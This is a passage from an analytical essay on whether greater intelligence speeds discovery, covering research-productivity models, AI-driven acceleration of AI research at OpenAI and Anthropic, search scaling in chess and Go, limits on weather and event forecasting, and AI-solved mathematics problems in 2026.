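Another line of evidence uses citations instead of economic data. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk measured whether papers and patents disrupt earlier work or build on it. Their index is the average score of later papers, where a paper scores +1 if it cites the new work but none of that work's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so people stop citing them.

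*Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) reports that the average index fell by about 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. It lists five studies that dispute the index or the size of the decline, and a 2026 review that defends it.

One objection is that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the index even if papers are no less original. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 2 percent chance of also citing any particular one of its references. If the paper has ten references, 18 percent of those who cite it will cite at least one of them. If it has 40, 55 percent will. Leaving aside later papers that cite only the references, the index falls from 0.63 to −0.11. Missing data are a similar problem, because a paper whose references are absent from the database gets the highest possible score, and such gaps are more common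 for older papers.

Even if the decline is real, it is a decline in the average paper's disruptiveness. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant. That would fit falling research productivity, since far more researchers were producing about the same number of breakthroughs, but it doesn't show that breakthroughs are running out.

### Progress can slow down without harder problems

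A larger research community may make less progress per person simply because its members have more to read. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this with researchers who each hold a level of knowledge. At random moments, a researcher either moves up one level by innovating or copies someone who knows more. In the model, every new level is as easy to reach as the last.

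In one version, everyone knows who is ahead. Those at the front innovate and the rest catch up. For a community of *N* researchers, the speed of progress is about √(2*N*/*π*). A hundred researchers advance about eight levels in the time each takes to act once, and 10,000 advance about 80. A hundred times as many researchers progress only ten times as fast because, in the larger community, less than 1 percent of actions are innovations and the rest are spent catching up.

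In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead, so researchers choose at random between innovating and copying. The speed of progress is then limited however many researchers there are, even though there is no limit to what they can discover. If they spend half their time on each activity, they can never advance faster than about 1.36 levels per unit of time. The best division of time raises this limit to about 1.44, while a single researcher who only innovated would advance at 1 level per unit of time.

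In the model, making researchers faster has a very different effect from adding more of them. Progress is twice as fast in both versions if everyone innovates and copies twice as fast, or if each innovation goes up two levels instead of one. Steeply diminishing returns to more researchers can therefore coexist with constant returns to better ones. The model is too simple to show that real science works this way, but it shows that a fall in output per researcher need not mean that problems are getting harder or that ability has stopped helping.

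Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, look for a related effect in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treat each noun as an idea, which counts as active once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years and stops counting after three years below that threshold. They find that new ideas multiplied after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and again after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each time, the number of active ideas rose toward a higher ceiling and then fell away from it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer.

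Lu and colleagues think that a successful approach draws so much attention that it leaves too few different ideas to combine into the next one. Of the researchers who changed subfield, 54 percent moved into AI. However, counting nouns is a poor way to measure ideas. A field may use fewer terms because it has settled on methods that work, and the count doesn't measure how well they work. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they need more years of data to judge the period since language models became popular.

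### Harder problems are not the same as useless intelligence

All these studies follow researchers of roughly fixed mental ability. Chip designers in 2014 had much better computers than those in 1971, but their brains were no different. Keeping up the same growth took 18 times as many designers. The data can't show how many would have been needed if each had been much more intelligent, because no such designers existed.

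Intelligence could raise *θ*, the constant in the production function that measures how much a researcher gets done. If problems become ten times harder and researchers become ten times better at solving them, research productivity stays level, although the returns to intelligence are large. If problems become ten times harder and researchers stay the same, research productivity falls by a factor of ten, and the returns to intelligence may be just as large. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with increasing, diminishing or bounded returns to intelligence.

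How much a smarter mind could gain also depends on why research productivity fell. Sobkowicz describes the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones's term for how much a newcomer must learn before reaching the frontier. A mind that learned ten times faster would largely escape this burden. Sobkowicz also cites an experiment in which grant evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower marks. Greater intelligence would help much less with that problem, because other people control the funding.

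### When improvements feed further improvements

AI research produces systems that can themselves do AI research. Suppose AI systems do all the work of finding better algorithms, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of these systems. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research input, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^*λ*, but the remaining problems also become 2^*β* times harder. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. In Kruel's searchlight analogy, 2^*λ* is the growth in the light's reach and 2^*β* is the growth in the distance to the next discovery.

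The ratio of the two parameters, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. Improvements are self-reinforcing if *r* is above 1. For example, if research input grew eightfold (three doublings) while efficiency grew sixteenfold (four doublings), *r* is 4/3, or about 1.33. We can estimate *r* without separating the effects of duplicated effort from those of harder problems.

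| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | about 5 |
| United States economy | about 0.3 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | about 0.8 |
| AI software | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The first two rows follow from Bloom and colleagues' figures. The estimate for Stockfish comes from 2024 work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The range for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2, is from a 2025 forecast by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Chips easily pass the test even though their research productivity fell 18-fold, so that fall is weak evidence about feedback. Denser chips did not lead to an explosion because they couldn't design and manufacture their successors unaided.

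A value of *r* slightly above 1 would not bring a sudden explosion either. If *r* is 1.2 and *λ* is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes 7 percent less time than the one before. The infinite series of doublings would then take about 15 times as long as the first, or seven and a half years if the first took six months. With Stockfish's value of *r* and the same *λ*, each doubling would take about 9 percent longer than the one before.

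### The argument from scarce computation

These estimates probably overstate what extra researchers can achieve, because the computing power available for experiments was growing at the same time. Suppose half the progress came from more researchers and half from more computation. An *r* of 1.2 would then drop to 0.6 if only the number of researchers could grow, and progress would slow.

Computation may be an even stricter bottleneck than this. An idea for training a large model may fail in a way that only a large experiment can reveal. If a company has enough computation to run 100 such experiments a month, adding a million AI researchers won't let it run more. This is a case of a more general model by Charles Jones, in which the tasks that machines can't speed up limit the growth of the whole economy.

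Better researchers can still help. If 5 of the 100 experiments succeed now, someone who could predict the results might raise that to 50. They couldn't get more than 100 successes unless they also found a way to learn the same thing from smaller experiments. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this helps less when researchers always need to test at the scale of the latest models.

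In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on the spending of four AI companies to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computation. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes, so scarce computation would not stop the feedback. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they were hardly substitutes. Data from so few companies is not enough to determine which version is right.

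### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that let outsiders look for feedback inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37 percent. A model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics in 2026 had a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47 percent.

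Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach that range in about five or six months at the newer rate, or about three years at the older one.

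OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives a similar explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power that had been idle.

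If so, the comparison with earlier years exaggerates the change. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is between two and three times that average, rather than seven times. OpenAI may also have changed how it divides text into pieces, which could have affected the earlier part of the curve.

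Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. The table shows figures from Kaplan, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The score combines the results of many tests.

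| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In 2026, loss may instead have shifted without a matching shift in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found a break from the earlier trend in OpenAI's loss but not in two broad measures of capability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

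We also don't know how low the loss can go. Some of the text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence near that minimum. A future plateau in the curve could therefore reflect a limit of the measure rather than a limit on intelligence.

### How much of the acceleration comes from intelligence

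METR has also looked for feedback at Anthropic, where its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this: most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of the computation used for Grok 4.

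Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the old pace of 1. This is the most direct estimate of feedback so far, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

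Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are another possible explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to these models. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

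Even the part that comes from AI is not all a return to intelligence, because an AI assistant can add labor without being better at research than the people it helps. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate for the whole company, a 12-fold increase in labor would have raised the speed of progress only 1.9-fold, or about 20 percent for each doubling of labor. Returns to labor would then be diminishing steeply, perhaps because computation was scarce. But the reports came from informal polls, and the best model may be too new to have affected the scores much.

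Output can also grow much faster than productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues that this implies individual productivity more than doubled, which is still far less than an eightfold increase.

To isolate the effect of intelligence, we would have to give weaker and stronger models the same problem, equipment and budget. METR came close to this in July 2026, when it introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would make equal progress on a problem. Agents make more progress than humans on smaller budgets but fall behind on larger ones, because they tend to find the easy improvements and then get stuck.

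METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight processors. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that early improvements, which mostly borrowed known techniques, cost about $200 in labor for each 1 percent of time saved. Later improvements were more original and cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent. The cost then stayed near that level while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. Contestants said good ideas were getting scarcer but their own skills and tools were improving. METR doubts that these two trends would keep offsetting each other over a longer range.

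METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The two weakest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, saved about as much time as $3,300 of human work would have. The dollar amounts are very uncertain, though the ranking of the models is more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1 percent gain cost humans $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

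This comparison is better evidence of returns to intelligence than either company's overall progress, because the stronger models succeeded where the weaker ones failed with the same equipment. But it covers only a few runs on one small problem, and stronger models have since replaced all six. The gains were also modest, at 1 to 1.5 percent for the best two models. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of their ideas worth keeping but described most of the changes as minor adjustments to settings.

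The experiment also bears on the argument about computation. Two leading human contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computation for all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. The agents spent 70 to 90 percent of their budgets on running experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. On a problem this small, an agent that could judge ideas better before testing them would need much less computation. Researchers working on the largest models can save less this way if some ideas fail only at full scale.

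## Games and forecasts, where performance has a measurable limit

Nobody knows the fastest possible time for a NanoGPT speedrun, so a plateau in the record could mean several things. In some other tasks, we can prove or estimate the best possible performance and see how close people and machines have come to it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years, so the best human play was already close to the limit.

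### Chess ratings and the value of search

Nobody has solved chess, but the strength of its players is easy to measure. The Elo scale converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player is expected to score 64 percent with a 100-point rating advantage, 76 percent with 200 points, and 91 percent with 400.

A chess program chooses a move by examining the positions that could follow, and more computation lets it examine more of them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had estimated 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. Programmers also wrote better software between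 1957 and 2019, so computation probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

A fairer test keeps the program the same and changes only the amount of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) does this with an engine that learned by playing against itself. The engine's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. If we count playing without search as one search, each doubling added about 110 points on average up to 10,000 searches, but only about 41 from 10,000 to 100,000.

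Draws may explain part of this drop. In 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Its score was 57 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points. If only the games that had a winner are counted, AlphaZero scored 96 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 565 points.

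Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If they are right, players draw more often as they approach perfection, so their ratings bunch together even if one player is much better than another at finding the rare winning chance. A perfect player that won one game in ten against a strong engine and drew the other nine would be rated only 35 points higher.

### Felten's argument about machine design

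In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question Good's intelligence explosion. Computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, an exponential rise in a machine's intelligence brings only a linear rise in its skill as a designer. Felten calculated that machine intelligence at time *T* would then grow in proportion to *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. He thought it very plausible that machine design worked this way, but did not claim to know.

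The argument depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 242 points, which quadruples the odds. If we measured a designer's skill by odds instead of ratings, Felten's feedback loop would make intelligence grow roughly as *T*^2.5, which is much faster than linear but still not an explosion. In ten times as long, intelligence would grow more than 300-fold, instead of somewhat more than tenfold.

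Neither scale measures how much better the next machine would be, which is what we need to know. Moore's law is a more direct example of machine design, but it doesn't measure this either, because the progress came from adding researchers and equipment, not from smarter designers.

Chess also has a finite number of positions, so a perfect strategy exists, and a player who reaches it can't improve further. Open-ended research may have no such limit, just as Chaitin's contest to name ever bigger numbers has none. Felten's conclusion doesn't depend on a ceiling, but a curve that flattens because players are running out of mistakes to correct is a poor guide to a field where nobody is close to perfect.

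### Better judgment and less search

Felten's graph also combines the effects of faster search and better judgment about which positions to search. AlphaZero's designers reported that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives a consistent range of 10 to 100 million for modern engines on ordinary computers. At 73 points per doubling, examining a thousandth as many positions should have put AlphaZero about 730 points behind Stockfish, but it finished 52 points ahead.

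The self-play engine shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Its developers trained a much smaller neural network to imitate the full one. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached 3,114 with 10,000.

If intelligence means needing few trials, AlphaZero was much more intelligent than its opponent. But it didn't necessarily use less computation, because its neural network did far more arithmetic for each position, on specialized processors, and it had played 44 million games against itself in training.

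AlphaZero did not reach the limit of playing strength in chess. By 2022 Stockfish was rated about 200 points above the version AlphaZero had beaten, and *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) states that the newer version was very likely considerably stronger than AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers had added a small neural network in 2020, combining learned evaluation with fast search.

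In the board game Go, human players were much further from the limit than Tinsley was in checkers. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from the rules alone, without human games, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of the moves had hardly changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals may have made some of this improvement by memorizing Go programs' opening moves, but the earlier plateau was clearly not the limit of human ability at Go.

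Even superhuman Go programs make serious mistakes. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which is stronger than any human player. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers then learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

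A weather forecaster needs accurate measurements as well as good judgment. If a forecast starts with a storm slightly too far west, the storm meets slightly different air, which changes its path and strength, and then the weather around it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea of a two-week limit on forecasts to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that such errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in 15 days. But each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by another five days, so better measurement would bring diminishing returns but no fixed limit.

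In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large features and then spread to the large ones. If an error takes five days to spread through the largest weather patterns, and 0.63 times as long at each halving of size, then measuring features half as large adds 3.1 days to the forecast and the next halving adds 2.0. Even an endless series of these improvements would bring the total to only 13.5 days.

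Lorenz later acknowledged that the 1969 model left out important processes. Vonich and Hakim cite newer simulations that put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim then looked for skill beyond these limits with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020 and used gradients to adjust the starting conditions so that each forecast better matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the conditions to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

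This was hindsight, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions. They argue that the result still challenges the limit, because no starting conditions should have worked for a month if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks. The forecasts they fitted to only 14 days of weather kept an advantage until about day 30, but they were fitted to the observed weather through day 14, so they tested only about two weeks of prediction.

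At four days, the adjustments reduced the error by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model. Much of the improvement in GraphCast therefore probably came from compensating for its own flaws rather than from better starting conditions.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument rests. They traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions without the errors that come with them. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time stays skillful for 9.3 days. In the version that moves forward an hour at a time, tiny errors grow much faster and skill lasts only 2.0 days. A month-long forecast in a model that suppresses small errors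 is therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also describe a barrier that has been overcome. Earlier researchers had estimated that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's models do it with about 40. As with sorting, the barrier applied only to one kind of method, in which a forecaster looks for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another.

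Weather forecasts made without hindsight still fall several days short of even the old two-week limit, so nobody has tested that limit in practice. If the limit is real, it exists because the measurements don't contain the answer, which is one of the five causes of a plateau. In that case, even a more intelligent forecaster would need better measurements to get past it.

### Forecasting tournaments

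We have to estimate the limit for questions about elections, wars or company sales from forecasters' scores, because no equation gives it. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A 20-point lead for the professionals means that they typically gave the right answer about 61 percent when the bots gave it 50 percent.

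| Season | Bots' average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The two teams were statistically tied, but four individual professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring.

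AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in September 2026. The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contest, because nobody ensures that the best human forecasters enter or put in the same effort. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

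Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the top AI systems on another benchmark, ForecastBench, were also statistically tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* and says AI models have not equaled superforecasters in its work for clients.

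### A shared limit or two curves crossing

Daniel Reeves thinks people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. He coauthored a 2010 study that found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, predicted sports results and film revenues only 3 to 6 percent better than simple statistical models. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, but far better at most other things.

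Scott Alexander gives about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their games unpredictable. He compares forecasters by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Compared with always answering 50 percent, markets scored 0.04 better on sports, while Metaculus's professionals scored 0.13 better on world events. World events therefore leave more room for skill than sports do.

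We can't tell from scores like these how much forecasters could still improve. Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the professionals' score is about 0.12. A perfect forecaster would score 0.12 if the likelier outcome of every question had a true 86 percent chance. But an ordinary forecaster could get the same score on questions that a better one would answer almost perfectly.

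Comparisons between forecasters are more informative. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The limit on forecasting accuracy was therefore well above ordinary human skill, though superforecasters may have reached it.

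Some evidence also suggests that more thinking helps when the information stays the same. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight AI models in two versions, one of which reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version won in all eight pairs. The GPT-5.1 bot's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. This shows that weaker forecasters hadn't reached the limit, but none of these bots was among the ten best, so the test doesn't show whether the strongest forecasters had.

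The bots could also stop near the human level if they mostly copy human forecasts, even where better forecasts are possible. They learn from human writing and can look up prices on prediction markets. Good Judgment argues that if an AI's forecasts are tied to those prices, they will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to the news.

The latest season slightly supports the idea of a plateau. If the bots had kept improving at the average rate they showed from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, they would have led by about 7 points in summer. But the margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the earlier rate is uncertain too. If answers vary as much as they did in spring, detecting a true lead of 3 points takes about 290 questions, or three seasons, and detecting a lead of 1 point takes about 2,600.

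In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. If the bots later lead by 10 or 20 points, the 2026 tie was only a point they passed as they improved. If they stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while their underlying models improve, a limit becomes more likely, especially if systems that don't use market prices stop at the same score. Giving a bot information that the others lack, as the startup Mantic already does with paywalled data, would then show whether a lack of information had held the bots back.

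Metaculus's tournament questions also resolve within months, so a plateau on them might not extend to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These questions matter more for discovery, because a scientist choosing between two experiments has to predict what each would show.

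## What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematicians need little besides time to think. They don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a telescope to become free, and they can read almost everything that earlier mathematicians proved. If greater intelligence leads to more discovery in any field, it should in mathematics, where few bottlenecks can hide the effect. Mathematicians also wrote down long lists of open problems before AI could attempt them, so we can count how many AI has solved.

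AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of the notable conjectures on Wikipedia were still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about two in every 100 such conjectures every three years. AI Impacts warns that its sample is probably biased.

### The results of 2026

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told a student that mathematics was "quite safe". According to *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026), he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea.

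Three months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as a straightforward query. Another Fields medalist, Timothy Gowers, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

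On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. One is a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, the study of symmetry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000.

The September result took far more computation. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed infinite in these equations. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If every agent ran throughout, the total was about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked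 Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to the same model. The most celebrated paper made progress on the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about √*x*. The model proved that the difference is at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10²⁴, that limit is about 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the hypothesis. The result is much weaker than the hypothesis, but nobody had previously proved a limit with any fixed exponent below 1. Later in October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

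On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the organizations that maintain Lean and its main library of proofs announced their "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

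Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters were still predicting a proof in 2035 just before the announcement. Five weeks earlier, Terence Tao thought a proof would need something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050".

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. In the six months to early December, AI systems and people, many of them using AI, resolved 32. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 fell between 1992 and 2025. The recent pace was therefore at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

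Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, they made up 78 of 372 results, or 21 percent. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample just by trying enough cases, so if AI had mainly been searching faster, we might expect counterexamples to make up an unusually large share of its results.

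### Were mathematicians near a ceiling?

The results are strong evidence that human mathematicians were not close to the limit of what anyone could discover from existing mathematics. Experts had been stuck on many of these problems for decades, and the models solved them without new instruments or data sources. On a smaller scale, GPT 5.6 Pro solved two problems at the first attempt after Gowers had spent considerable time on them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

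Like AlphaFold, these results are weaker evidence against Chollet's claim that there is a ceiling on learning from limited experience, because a language model has read far more mathematics than any person. They are stronger evidence against his view that external tools can make up for people's limited memory and speed, because these problems were still open even though mathematicians have had computers and searchable libraries for decades.

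### What a solution cost

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the cost of that computation at very roughly $100 to $1,000. It also reports that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, and that 42 percent had a complete Lean proof.

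These figures leave out the failed attempts, and OpenAI has not published how long those took. The table assumes that each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours.

| What counts as a success | Number | Success rate | Hours per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 32 | $1,100–$11,000 |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% | 51 | $1,700–$17,000 |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% | 77 | $2,600–$26,000 |

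The last row will improve as OpenAI adds Lean files. Hindustan Times counted only 127 problems with Lean code at first. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired 14 others. The cost per success could be higher than in the table because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may use its whole budget on a failed attempt. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis also took more work than the standard procedure.

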